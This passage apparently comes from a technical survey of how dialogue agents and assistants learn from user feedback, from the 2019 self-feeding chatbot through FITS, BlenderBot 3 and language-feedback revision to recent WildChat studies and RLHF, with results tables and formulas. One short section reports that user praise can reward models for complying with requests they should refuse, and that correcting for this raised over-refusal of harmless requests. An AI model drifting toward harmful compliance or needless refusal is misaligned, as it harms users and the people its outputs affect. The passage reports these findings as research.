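The other experiments used the classifier trained on 1,000 ratings. Its scores imply that in 1,000 turns with 380 dissatisfied partners, it would catch about 320 of them and miss 60, and would also flag about 60 partners who were content. That leaves 620 messages for the agent to imitate, roughly one in ten of which would come from someone unhappy with the last reply. Mistakes may be more common in live use, which would include the kind of borderline replies that Hancock and colleagues discarded.

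### What the conversations were worth

Hancock and colleagues measured the agent's dialogue ability with hits@1/20, which is how often a model ranks the true reply first among 20 candidates. The other 19 were random lines from the same test set, so guessing would score 5%. The table shows the average scores over 20 training runs for different amounts of conversation between people.

| Added from the agent's conversations | 20,000 human examples | 40,000 | 60,000 | 131,000 |
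|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.3 | 36.2 | 39.1 | 44.7 |
| 60,000 messages to imitate | 35.4 | 37.9 | 40.2 | 45.0 |
| 20,000 pieces of feedback | 35.0 | 38.9 | 41.1 | 45.4 |
| 60,000 pieces of feedback | 37.8 | 40.6 | 42.2 | 45.8 |
| 60,000 of each | 39.7 | 42.0 | 43.3 | 46.3 |

Training on the agent's own conversations helped at every size of the initial training set, and messages and feedback together helped more than either alone. The gain was largest, 9.4 points, when the agent started with only 20,000 human examples. With all the added data, that agent scored slightly higher than one trained only on 60,000 human examples. About 120,000 examples from deployment therefore improved the score about as much as 40,000 more from conversations between people. The deployment examples would still be cheaper if the agent had real users, because nobody would have to be paid to produce them.

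With all 131,000 human examples, the gain shrank to 1.6 points. Even that is hard to obtain by other means, since Hancock and colleagues estimate that each additional point at this level requires tens of thousands of human examples. But changing the network raised scores much more. On the original PersonaChat test, the best earlier model without profiles had scored 34.9%, while the new Transformer scored 49.6% without deployment data and 51.7% with it.

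About 20,000 pieces of feedback helped the agent as much as 60,000 saved messages to imitate, even though nearly half of the feedback would have made no sense as a reply. Hancock and colleagues' explanation is that each piece of feedback addresses a mistake, while the saved messages come from stretches of conversation that were already going well. It may also matter that a suggestion answers something a person wrote, as the replies in the test do, whereas a saved message answers the agent, whose lines were often odd.

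If feedback is useful because it addresses mistakes, it should be most useful when it addresses the agent's current ones. Hancock and colleagues tested this with 20,000 human examples and 40,000 pieces of feedback. The score was 36.7% when the original agent had collected all the feedback and 37.1% when a retrained agent had collected the second half, a small but statistically significant difference. Messages to imitate showed no such effect, with scores of 35.4% and 35.3%.

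They also tried using the agent's own replies as examples, which made the agent much worse. Adding 33,000 of them to 20,000 human examples lowered the score from 30.3% to 19.3%. Keeping only the replies that the classifier scored above 0.5 still lowered it to 22.7%. Even with 131,000 human examples, the filtered replies lowered the score from 44.7% to 40.4%.

In the 2016 simulations, reward-based imitation had improved an agent by training it on its own rewarded answers. Those answers were known to be right, whereas a score above 0.5 only meant that the user did not seem annoyed. Hancock and colleagues therefore trained another classifier to pick out replies rated 5. With more than 34,000 training examples, its precision reached at most 0.70, even when it needed to find only a tenth of the good replies. Complaints are easier to detect because they resemble one another, with most expressing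 confusion or asking what the agent means. After a good reply, the conversation just continues, and recognising that the reply was good requires already knowing what a sensible reply would be.

The classifier was more useful for filtering the human messages. When Hancock and colleagues included the messages it had marked as dissatisfied, the score fell by 1.2 points with 20,000 human examples and by 0.6 points with 131,000.

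### Paid partners and a symmetrical conversation

The users in the experiment were crowdworkers who had agreed to chat for ten turns, and they answered the agent's questions about its mistakes because that was part of the job. The experiment therefore could not measure how many unpaid users would answer such a question, or how many would leave the chat.

Hancock and colleagues presented the work at the ACL conference in July 2019. They did not have people chat with the improved agent and judge whether its conversation was better. Their evidence is the ranking score, and a model can often pick the true reply from among 19 random ones by recognising the topic. When the list grew to 10,000 candidates, which is closer to live use, the agent trained on 20,000 human examples ranked the true reply first 0.8% of the time. The additional data raised this to 2.0%. With 131,000 human examples, the additional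 data raised the score from 2.5% to 2.8%. These figures are low partly because many of the 10,000 candidates would have been acceptable, but both versions of the test count only the true reply as correct.

Imitating users also depends on both speakers playing the same role, as two people do when getting to know each other, so that anything one says could serve as a model for the other. An assistant that imitated its users would learn to ask for recipes and bug fixes instead of supplying them. Hancock and colleagues acknowledge that the saved messages might be useless in such a setting, but expect the feedback to remain usable. Recognising dissatisfaction and learning from what the user says about it are therefore the parts of the design that matter most for today's assistants.

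### How often real users say they are dissatisfied

Systems such as OpenClaw-RL still infer satisfaction from the user's next message, but they use a general language model instead of the 2019 classifier. Since 2025, several groups have checked how much can be learned from real users' follow-up messages.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of conversations with language models, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The latter comes from a website where people compare models. They counted four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, pointing it out with a correction, and asking for something that was missing. Praise was rare, but negative feedback was very common by this count. In 34 WildChat conversations, it appeared in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards.

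Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, got a very different figure from the same collection. They had a language model sort 10,000 follow-up messages and found no explicit feedback in 82% of them, negative feedback in 17% and positive feedback in 1%. Liu and colleagues read fewer conversations, but by hand. The figures probably differ mainly because the two groups count different things as feedback. Liu and colleagues treat "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as a sign that the first plot fell short, but it could equally be the next step in a task that is going well.

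Explicit complaints are much rarer. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined 40,000 conversations with a large Chinese assistant and found 10,337 cases in which the user repeated a request and 4,773 in which the user rephrased one, but only 199 complaints and 65 clicks on the "dislike" button. They still used regular expressions to find the complaints, then checked them with a language model. By comparison, workers in the 2019 test were dissatisfied in more than a third of turns, and the logged conversations suggest that they usually said so bluntly.

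Even so, users give far more feedback in their messages than through buttons. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) analysed nine weeks of conversations between 372 Google developers and an internal coding assistant. About 8% of turns expressed positive or negative sentiment, nearly all of it negative, while developers used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in only 0.6% of turns.

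The 2019 agent's question about its mistake may also come too late for a real user. Hong and colleagues sampled 2,000 complaints and found that over 83% of conversations ended immediately after the assistant responded badly to the complaint. They did not test an assistant that asked what it should have said.

### What other readers can detect

Language models' assessments of conversations agree fairly well with those of human readers. Nam and colleagues' automatic labels matched their own judgements in 75% of 150 messages. Agreement was highest for negative messages, at 85%. The model at first labelled pasted error messages as anger, so they added a step to separate the developer's words from the error log. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a language model's satisfaction scores agreed with a manual review in over 87% of cases.

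Neither comparison shows that the users themselves felt that way. Nam and colleagues found an association between sentiment and button clicks, but only 32 turns had both a clear sentiment and a click. Developers whose messages were more negative were also somewhat less likely to use the assistant the following month, but the correlation was only 0.15, and many other things affect whether people keep using a tool.

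*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest modern counterpart to the 2019 test. It tested whether a model could tell from a user's next message that the previous reply had dissatisfied them, using conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked such replies. Of the 824 messages in the data, 17.8% followed a marked reply. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, roughly the average precision over all thresholds, so random guessing gets 17.8%.

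| Method | User's message | With the assistant's reply | With the user's previous message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no examples | 25.9 | 19.9 | 23.7 |
| BERT-small, trained on the task | 33.1 | 33.0 | 33.2 |
| Anomaly detector (LOF) | 20.0 | 27.5 | 32.8 |

All of these scores are only slightly better than chance. GPT-5.1, given the same kind of input as the 2019 classifier (the agent's reply and the user's reaction), was barely better than guessing. Saito and colleagues found that it could mistake an ordinary change of topic for displeasure. The anomaly detector, which looks for messages unlike the rest, improved when it could compare a message with the same user's previous one. In one example, a user asks for an Instagram profile text and then writes only "SHORTER". The change from a full request to a single word is more informative than the word alone.

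With so few messages, the ranking of the methods could easily change. The contrast with 2019 is still large enough to matter, because the person in the conversation supplied the label in both cases. The older chatbot often replied with nonsense, and people said so. A modern assistant's failures are subtler, and a dissatisfied user may move on to the next request without mentioning them.

If the user's reaction contains so little information, a model might do better by judging the assistant's reply directly. Hong and colleagues tested 26 language models on 2,000 replies, half of which had received positive user feedback and half negative. The models saw the conversation up to and including the reply, but not what the user said next. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, classified 75.3% of the replies correctly. It recognised 89.1% of the replies that had received positive feedback but only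 61.5% of those that had received negative feedback. All 26 models were better at recognising the positive replies, and DeepSeek V3 recognised just 11.6% of the negative ones. A model that Hong and colleagues trained on user feedback was more balanced and classified 77.2% of the replies correctly.

Many of the bad replies were too long, dull or insensitive rather than wrong, which may be why the models failed to detect them. The result supports Hancock and colleagues' decision to use the user's reaction as well. It also shows that user feedback can teach a model something about users' preferences that general training has not.

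### When the user's reaction misjudges the reply

Even when correctly detected, a user's dissatisfaction can be a poor guide to the quality of a reply. Peng and colleagues noticed that users complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request. Liu and colleagues found that some users praise a model for complying with a request it should have refused, so training on praise would encourage this behaviour. Refusals made up under 3% of replies in their data.

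A few such cases can have a large effect. Peng and colleagues used feedback from WildChat to train a reward model, a network that scores answers. They used a language model to look for complaints about justified refusals and corrected 572 of about 186,000 labels. The corrections raised the share of test cases in which the smaller of their two reward models scored a proper refusal above a harmful answer from 28.5% to 90.4%. On harmless requests, however, the share of cases in which it scored a helpful answer above a refusal fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

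Other reactions are reasonable but apply only to one person. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Training on this complaint might produce an assistant that gives everyone vegan recipes. The researchers had a language model judge whether each piece of negative feedback should apply to all users who asked the same question, and it judged that only 47.9% should.

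### Whether the noise outweighs the signal

Results from training on this feedback are mixed. Liu and colleagues trained two small models with KTO, a method that makes answers more likely if users liked them and less likely if they did not. Their automatic method for identifying feedback found only 36% of the feedback they had labeled themselves. The table shows scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short written questions, and WildBench, a set of harder requests from real users.

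| Model | Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | LMSYS feedback | 6.09 | 21.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | WildChat feedback | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Mistral-7B | LMSYS feedback | 3.88 | −18.8 |
| Mistral-7B | WildChat feedback | 5.08 | 11.7 |

The weaker model, Mistral-7B, improved, especially with the WildChat data. Vicuna-7B gained almost nothing on the short questions and got worse on the harder ones. Liu and colleagues also tried training on answers revised using the feedback, again with mixed results.

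Peng and colleagues had more success by first dropping the messages with no clear feedback. They sorted the rest into four levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction. A relevant follow-up question counted as mildly positive, much as the 2019 agent treated a conversation that carried on normally as a sign of satisfaction. Their larger reward model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 86.0% on RewardBench, a standard test, while conventional reward models scored between 84.8% and 95.1%. It scored 69.7% on the hard part of a test of whether reward models can ignore length and style, against 62.8% for the best of the others. For the same amount of data, feedback from more users gave better results, presumably because individual quirks average out.

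Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that earlier results understate how useful the feedback is because the usual way of measuring its value is flawed. They asked models to revise answers that real users had complained about, either with or without the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of the problems with the complaint and 70% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B resolved 53% and 26%. These percentages are rough, because another language model judged whether each problem had been resolved, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators on these real cases.

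In a more reliable, controlled version of the experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues inserted known errors into good answers, wrote the feedback with a language model, and found close agreement between the judge and human annotators. Qwen3-8B fixed 49% of the errors with no feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was, and 81% when told how to fix it. This order is consistent with Weston's experiments, where the network learned more from corrections than from a plain "no". Here, though, the feedback guided a single revision and the model's weights did not change.

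They then had a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare the revisions side by side without seeing the feedback. In the controlled cases where Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the error only with the help of feedback, the better answer was known, but the judge chose it just 54.6% of the time. In the rest, it called a tie or chose the answer that still contained the error, often because of improvements in style. Liu and colleagues had made a similar comparison with a reward model and found that answers written with the user's feedback were no better than fresh ones. That result may come partly from the judge, which was least reliable on errors that a model could not find without the user's help.

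## Written feedback against ratings in one experiment (2022)

In the 2016 experiment with human teachers, people wrote the comments, but the numeric rewards came from an answer key. Six years later the same laboratory, by then part of Meta, collected comments and ratings from the same people about the same replies. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), again including Weston, trained two chatbots on each kind of feedback separately, and crowdworkers judged the results. Both chatbots learned more from corrections than from comments. Ratings worked about as well as comments for one chatbot and better for the other.

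### Feedback on every reply

The chatbots had to help people with everyday tasks, usually by searching the internet. Xu and colleagues asked 152 crowdworkers to suggest tasks and received 1,108, such as finding small hypoallergenic dogs or choosing gravel for a driveway. The workers also described what would count as success.

In the main experiment, a worker picked a task and discussed it with a chatbot, marking each reply as satisfactory or not. If not, the worker wrote a comment saying what was wrong and chose a cause: a poor search query, poor use of the search results, or something else. Depending on the cause, the worker then supplied a better query, the relevant passage from the results, or a better reply. The experiment therefore recorded the complaint and the correction separately. In 2019, when the chatbot asked about its mistakes, it had received usable replies, instructions and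 mixtures of the two.

The chatbot used the correction in its next turn, either searching with the worker's query or giving the worker's reply as its own. So even a poor chatbot could make progress on the task, and independent workers judged that 90.4% of the conversations completed their task.

The resulting dataset, FITS (Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search), has over 14,000 conversations and 210,000 messages, half of them from chatbots. In the first batch of training data, workers accepted 52% of the replies and divided the rest fairly evenly among the three causes.

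Both chatbots had about 3 billion parameters and composed their own sentences instead of picking them from a list. BlenderBot 2 used one network to write a search query and another to write a reply based on the documents it found. SeeKeR also wrote out the relevant piece of knowledge after searching, then based its reply on that.

### How each signal trained the chatbots

Xu and colleagues used the 2019 method for the comments. They trained the chatbot to predict the comment from the conversation, with special markers to distinguish comments from ordinary replies. The corrected replies were simpler to use because the chatbot could imitate them directly.

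The workers' search queries and chosen passages served as feedback on individual components of the system. The queries trained the component that writes queries, and the passages trained SeeKeR's knowledge step. BlenderBot 2 has no such step, so it learned to predict the passages as an extra task, much as it did with comments.

A rating gives the chatbot nothing to imitate, and Xu and colleagues tried three ways of using ratings. Two of them use a reward model, a network of 311 million parameters trained to predict whether a worker would accept a reply. In reranking, the chatbot generates several replies and sends the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the chatbot's weights. In reward-based learning, the chatbot generates replies to conversations in the training data and then trains on the highest-scoring ones.

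The third method, Director, builds the judgement into the chatbot. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, start from the problem that ordinary language-model training cannot use examples of what not to say. They give the model a second output, a classifier that estimates whether the text would still belong to a good reply after each possible next word. The two outputs combine by Bayes' rule:

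$$P(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1}, \text{good}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})\,P(\text{good} \mid x_{1:t})$$

The first factor is the usual probability of the next word $x_t$, and the second comes from the classifier. Suppose a user has asked for small dogs, and the language model gives "Labrador" a probability of 0.5, "poodle" 0.4 and "cat" 0.1. If the classifier gives these words 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the products are 0.10, 0.28 and 0.01. Dividing each product by their sum gives "poodle" the highest probability, 0.72. Accepted replies train both outputs, while rejected ones train only the classifier. Reranking can only choose among finished replies, so it fails if all of them are bad, but Director can steer a reply as the chatbot writes it.

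### Comments did not beat ratings

Workers tested each version by chatting with it and judging its replies as they went. The table shows the percentage of replies they considered good.

| Feedback | Method | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 33.2 | 49.3 |
| Comments | Prediction | 37.0 | 51.3 |
| Ratings | Reward-based learning | 36.4 | not tested |
| Ratings | Reranking | 36.1 | 53.7 |
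| Ratings | Director | 37.8 | 55.5 |
| Corrected replies | Imitation | 40.3 | 52.2 |
| Component feedback | Imitation | 42.0 | 56.7 |
| Component feedback and ratings | Director | 47.0 | 59.1 |

Comments raised BlenderBot 2's score by 3.8 points and SeeKeR's by 2.0, though the latter gain was not statistically significant. Ratings alone, used with Director, raised BlenderBot 2's score by 4.6 points and SeeKeR's by 6.2. Yes-or-no ratings therefore improved the chatbots at least as much as comments explaining what was wrong.

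In 2016 the comments had been far more useful than the rewards. One likely reason for the difference is that many of the 2016 comments contained the right answer, whereas FITS recorded the better reply separately. Another is that every reply in FITS had a rating, but only the unsatisfactory ones had a comment. The test may also favour ratings, because workers made the same judgement that the rating methods had learned to predict.

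The table also compares methods as much as kinds of feedback. Xu and colleagues tried three ways of using ratings and only one way of using comments, and they say another method might get more from the comments. Predicting a comment is an indirect way to learn from it, because the chatbot practises writing "you didn't answer my question" and has to get better at answering questions as a side effect.

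Component feedback showed the chatbot where it had gone wrong as well as what to do instead. It raised SeeKeR's score by 7.4 points, compared with 2.9 for corrected replies. The share of its replies that failed because of a bad search query fell from 11.9% to 8.6%, and the share that failed because of poor use of the results fell from 12.5% to 10.5%. BlenderBot 2 also wrote better queries, but its failures from poor use of the results rose from 18.6% to 20.8%, perhaps because it had no separate step that could be trained on the chosen passages. Both chatbots did best with component feedback and ratings together.

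The experiment can't settle whether written feedback is better or worse than RLHF, because reward-based learning, despite its name, differed from the RLHF that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. The chatbot learned by imitating its best answers, without reinforcement learning, and nobody compared several answers to the same request. With this method, BlenderBot 2 gave more good replies, but workers' average rating of whole conversations fell from 3.09 to 2.83 out of 5.

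The experiment also can't show how much feedback ordinary users would give, because all the workers were on Amazon Mechanical Turk and commenting was part of their paid work. Xu and colleagues expected that asking the public for this much detail might put people off using the system at all.

The researchers put the improved chatbots back into conversation and collected a second batch of feedback. When they retrained the best version of SeeKeR on the enlarged dataset, the word overlap between its replies and the workers' corrections rose from 20.9 to 21.5 out of 100 on unfamiliar tasks. The enlarged training set had about three quarters more conversations, so the gain may come from the extra data rather than from feedback on newer mistakes.

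### BlenderBot 3 meets the public

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger chatbot that was also trained on the feedback given to the small ones. It had 175 billion parameters and could search the internet and remember earlier conversations. On the FITS tasks, 64.8% of its replies were good, compared with 43.0% for OPT-175B, the language model it was built on, when that model was given a few examples. Component feedback from FITS was only part of BlenderBot 3's training, so the whole difference can't be attributed to it.

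In August 2022, Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. Users could click thumbs up or thumbs down on any message, choose a reason for disliking it, and write a comment. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that users who agreed to share their data supplied over 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. In the first three and a half months, 31% of users clicked at least once, but they reacted to only about 4.5% of the chatbot's messages.

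User reactions were less reliable than paid crowdworkers' judgements. Crowdworkers reviewed messages that users had disliked as nonsensical and considered 53% of them good. A reward model trained on about 94,000 user reactions agreed with crowdworkers on 80.7% of test messages, while one trained on about 23,000 crowdworkers' judgements agreed on 88.8%. The second model had an advantage because crowdworkers also labelled the test messages, but combining user reactions with crowdworkers' judgements raised agreement only to 89.2%.

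Training the chatbot to imitate users, as in 2019, now made its replies worse. Crowdworkers considered only 66% of the users' messages good, compared with 83% of the chatbot's, partly because some users were abusive or were trying to provoke it. In tests with a smaller version of BlenderBot 3, adding the users' messages to the training data lowered the estimated share of good replies from 82.9% to 79.0%.

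Xu, Ju and colleagues used a reward model to sort the chatbot's own replies into good and bad ones. They then trained a new version, BlenderBot 3x, to imitate the good replies and to make the words of the bad ones less likely. Crowdworkers considered 94.4% of its replies good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. The reward model had learned from paid judgements as well as users' clicks, so the improvement did not come from public feedback alone. The training did not use the users' written comments, so it did not test how useful they were.

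### Training on revised answers

A comment describes what is wrong with an answer, but a model has to work out a better one. A large language model can often do this if given its original answer and the comment together. Developers can then train it on the revised answer without the comment in the input, so that it learns to give the better answer the first time.

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) describe an early form of this method in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*. They had an InstructGPT model summarise 100 Reddit posts and wrote a comment on each summary themselves. The model wrote 20 revisions of each summary, and a program picked the revision closest in meaning to the comment, because comments often described what the summary should contain. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on the chosen revisions.

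Evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to those written by Reddit users 51% of the time. The figure was 44% for GPT-3 trained on the unrevised summaries and 35% for InstructGPT itself. The test had only 100 posts, so each figure has a standard error of about five points, and the benefit of revising the summaries before training was uncertain.

The method also needed a very large model. In a separate test, models had to remove specified offensive words from a sentence. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.7% for a version with about 6.7 billion.

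Comments alone gave weaker results in a larger experiment. For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), hired annotators commented on 5,000 summaries. They also wrote an ideal summary of each post, a harder standard for the models to meet. This time, training on 100 revisions produced a worse model than the one that wrote the original summaries. With all 5,000 revisions, the trained model beat the annotators' summaries 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model trained on the annotators' summaries and 22.5% for the model that wrote the originals.

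The annotators had also said which of two other summaries of each post they preferred. Because the comments and comparisons came from the same people and concerned the same posts, this is a closer test of the two kinds of feedback than the FITS experiment. Scheurer and colleagues trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the original model. This beat every form of training they tried, including training on revisions, but it required generating 64 summaries for each post. When the reward model chose among 64 summaries from the model trained on revisions, the win rate reached 50.8% in a separate evaluation, so the comments and comparisons evidently provided different information.

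Much of the improvement in the revised summaries came from giving the model a second try. Evaluators preferred the revision to the original 59.4% of the time when the model had not seen a comment and 63.9% when it had. Choosing the best of five revisions made with the comment raised this to 69.1%. The comment made more difference to the particular fault the annotator had pointed out, which the model fixed in 49.6% of revisions with the comment and 30.8% without.

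Some of the FITS researchers tried the same idea on chatbots that were too small to follow an instruction to revise. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) kept all the comments in FITS but only a fifth of the ratings and corrections, since a real chatbot would receive fewer of those. They used the remaining corrections to train a separate 3-billion-parameter model, the reply corrector, which takes in the conversation, the bad reply and the comment, and writes a better reply. In one example, a worker complains that the chatbot has changed the subject too quickly and suggests talking about fruit drinks, which gives the corrector a topic to return to. A comment like "You are talking nonsense!" would give it very little information, so Shi and colleagues left out corrections for comments that seemed too vague.

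BlenderBot 2 then trained on the corrector's replies, along with replies that people or a satisfaction classifier had judged good. The share of good replies rose from 33.2% to 41.9%, compared with 39.4% for training on the one-fifth of the corrections alone. Adding Director raised it to 45.5%.

The automatic scores measure word overlap with the workers' corrections. Predicting comments, with only a fifth of them used, lowered BlenderBot 2's score from 14.4 to 13.1. Asking the original chatbot to revise its replies, as Scheurer and colleagues had done with a much larger model, gave 14.2. The full method scored 16.7, or 15.7 without the corrector's replies. In this test, revision was therefore a better use of comments than prediction, but it accounted for less than half of the full method's gain.

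### Rewriting answers to real users

By 2025, even an 8-billion-parameter model could revise its answers by following an instruction. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), again including Weston, returned to the method in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, using messages from WildChat users. They had GPT-4o sort the messages and found that 26.5% asked for another attempt and gave some feedback on the first. Only 1.3% were positive. As with the other counts from this collection, the figure depends on what qualifies as feedback, which here includes clarifications and requests for more detail.

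After such a message, Llama-3.1-8B rewrites its previous answer. The rewrite $y^+$ and the original $y^-$ form a pair, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer the rewrite. DPO is a way of learning from comparisons without reinforcement learning. For each pair, it maximises

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x, p)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x, p)}\right]\right)$$

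Here $x$ is the conversation before the answer, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how sharply training separates the two answers. A language model writes $p$, a short description of the user's preferences (such as a liking for statistics), from the user's earlier conversations. The user's complaint affects training only through the rewrite and doesn't appear in the formula.

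The table compares this method with one in which the model writes a new answer without seeing the old one or the complaint. The first column gives the percentage of cases in which OpenAI's o3 model predicted that a real user would prefer the answer to ChatGPT's original one. The other two columns give results on standard tests without user histories.

| Model | WildChat users | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
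|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| New answers without feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites using feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |

On the standard tests, the model improved nearly as much without the users' feedback. This resembles the earlier result with summaries, where a second try already helped a good deal. The feedback mattered more for the WildChat users, adding 5.7 points. In a small study, ten people preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 72.6% of the time.

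The method also depended on a reward model. Jin and colleagues used one to discard any rewrite that scored lower than the original answer, and they applied other quality filters. Without filtering, the gains over the original Llama shrank to 2.5 points for WildChat users and an average of 3.3 on the standard tests. Another version used the reward model to rank 64 new answers to each request, taking the user's preferences into account. It scored 77.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, far above the rewrite version, and did about as well as that version for WildChat users. Ranking without the user's preferences scored 77.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, so most of the gain on that test came from general judgements of quality.

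Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's side of the conversations with answers generated by Llama, to avoid training on ChatGPT's output. The users' messages were real, but they were responses to ChatGPT, not to the answers that Llama rewrote. A user might thus complain about a missing detail that Llama's answer already contained. This makes the feedback noisier, and the experiment can't show how well the method would work with people reacting to Llama itself.

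For mathematics, the users were simulated. Jin and colleagues took 10,000 incorrect solutions in which human annotators had already marked the faulty steps, and generated messages that located a mistake without correcting it, such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." Training on rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. This result depends on unusually well-informed feedback, because real users who ask for help may not be able to say which step is wrong.

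### Judging the original answer in hindsight

The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues published in March 2026 skips the rewriting. It recalculates the probability of each word in the original answer once the model has seen the user's next message, as OpenClaw-RL does with a judge's hint. For the word $y_i$ in an answer to conversation $x$, followed by the user's message $o$, the training signal is the hindsight log-ratio

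$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the words before $y_i$.

In the example about whether water is wet, the user wanted only a yes or no, but the model replied, "YES, water is wet." Suppose the model originally gave "YES" a probability of 0.70 and the comma after it 0.80, and that given the complaint, it gives them 0.95 and 0.10. The log-ratio for "YES" is $\log(0.95/0.70) \approx 0.31$, so training makes that word more likely. The log-ratio for the comma is $\log(0.10/0.80) \approx -2.08$, so training makes the comma, and therefore the words that follow it, much less likely.

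If the user instead asks an unrelated question, such as the product of 27 and 4, the probabilities hardly change and the log-ratios stay near zero. Unrelated messages had little effect in the examples Kleine Buening and colleagues examined. This matters because many users change the subject without commenting on the answer.

The prompt for the second calculation includes an instruction to treat the user's next message as guidance for the model's answer. Without such an instruction, the method could favor the answers that users complain about. The complaint "I said YES or NO only" is most likely to follow an answer that was too long, so a model that only predicted which answer came before it would give the long answer a higher probability.

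The earlier results for this method came from a part of WildChat selected for signs of dissatisfaction or requests for changes, about 3% of the whole. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on the same number of randomly chosen conversations:

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
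| Arena-Hard, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The selected conversations improved every score slightly. Random ones gave smaller gains and a small loss in mathematics and coding. Two versions of another model, Olmo3-7B, gained only 0.9 and 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 from the selected conversations. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best when a model is already good at interpreting what the user's message implies about its answer.

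When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the assistant's answers in WildChat, its AlpacaEval score dropped from 37.9% to 18.9%, so the gains did not come from copying those answers. Many of the answers came from older, weaker models, and users had often been dissatisfied with the answers.

The method had its most striking results with simulated users. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B summarised Reddit posts for a user who liked short, casual answers suitable for beginners. The trained model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges, and more than 95% after 200. When the user's preferences were reversed after 250 exchanges, the model adapted. But Qwen3-8B both played the user and judged the summaries, so the model was trained on feedback from the same system that evaluated it. In another experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled both roles, and Qwen3-8B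 learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones. In both experiments the researchers chose the preferences, and the simulated users reacted to every answer, whereas most of WildChat's real users gave a model much less to learn from.

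## How RLHF turned human judgements into a reward model

Most of the methods described so far need someone to react to each answer the agent learns from. RLHF needs far fewer reactions, because a reward model trained on a limited number of comparisons can score all the other answers.

Four papers, all co-written by Paul Christiano, took this method from video games to general-purpose assistants. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to writing style and summaries, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) concentrated on summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues,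 2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which follow many kinds of written instructions.

| Paper | Who judged | What they compared | Number of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Contractors, sometimes the researchers | Two video clips of 1–2 seconds | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per game |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Freelancers hired through Scale AI | Four continuations or summaries of one text | 5,000 per style, up to 60,000 per summary task |
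| Stiennon and colleagues | Freelancers whom the researchers trained | Two summaries of one Reddit post | 64,832 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 contractors | Four to nine answers to one request | Rankings for about 33,000 requests |

### Clips of robots and video games

Christiano and colleagues were interested in tasks such as scrambling an egg, where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily write a formula for it. These agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, too much for a person to score in full. The researchers therefore gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of the task and showed them pairs of short clips of the agent. A contractor took three to five seconds to pick the better clip, call the two equal or say that they could not be compared.

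The agent kept training while the comparisons came in. The reward model learned from all the comparisons collected by then, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent to earn high predicted rewards.

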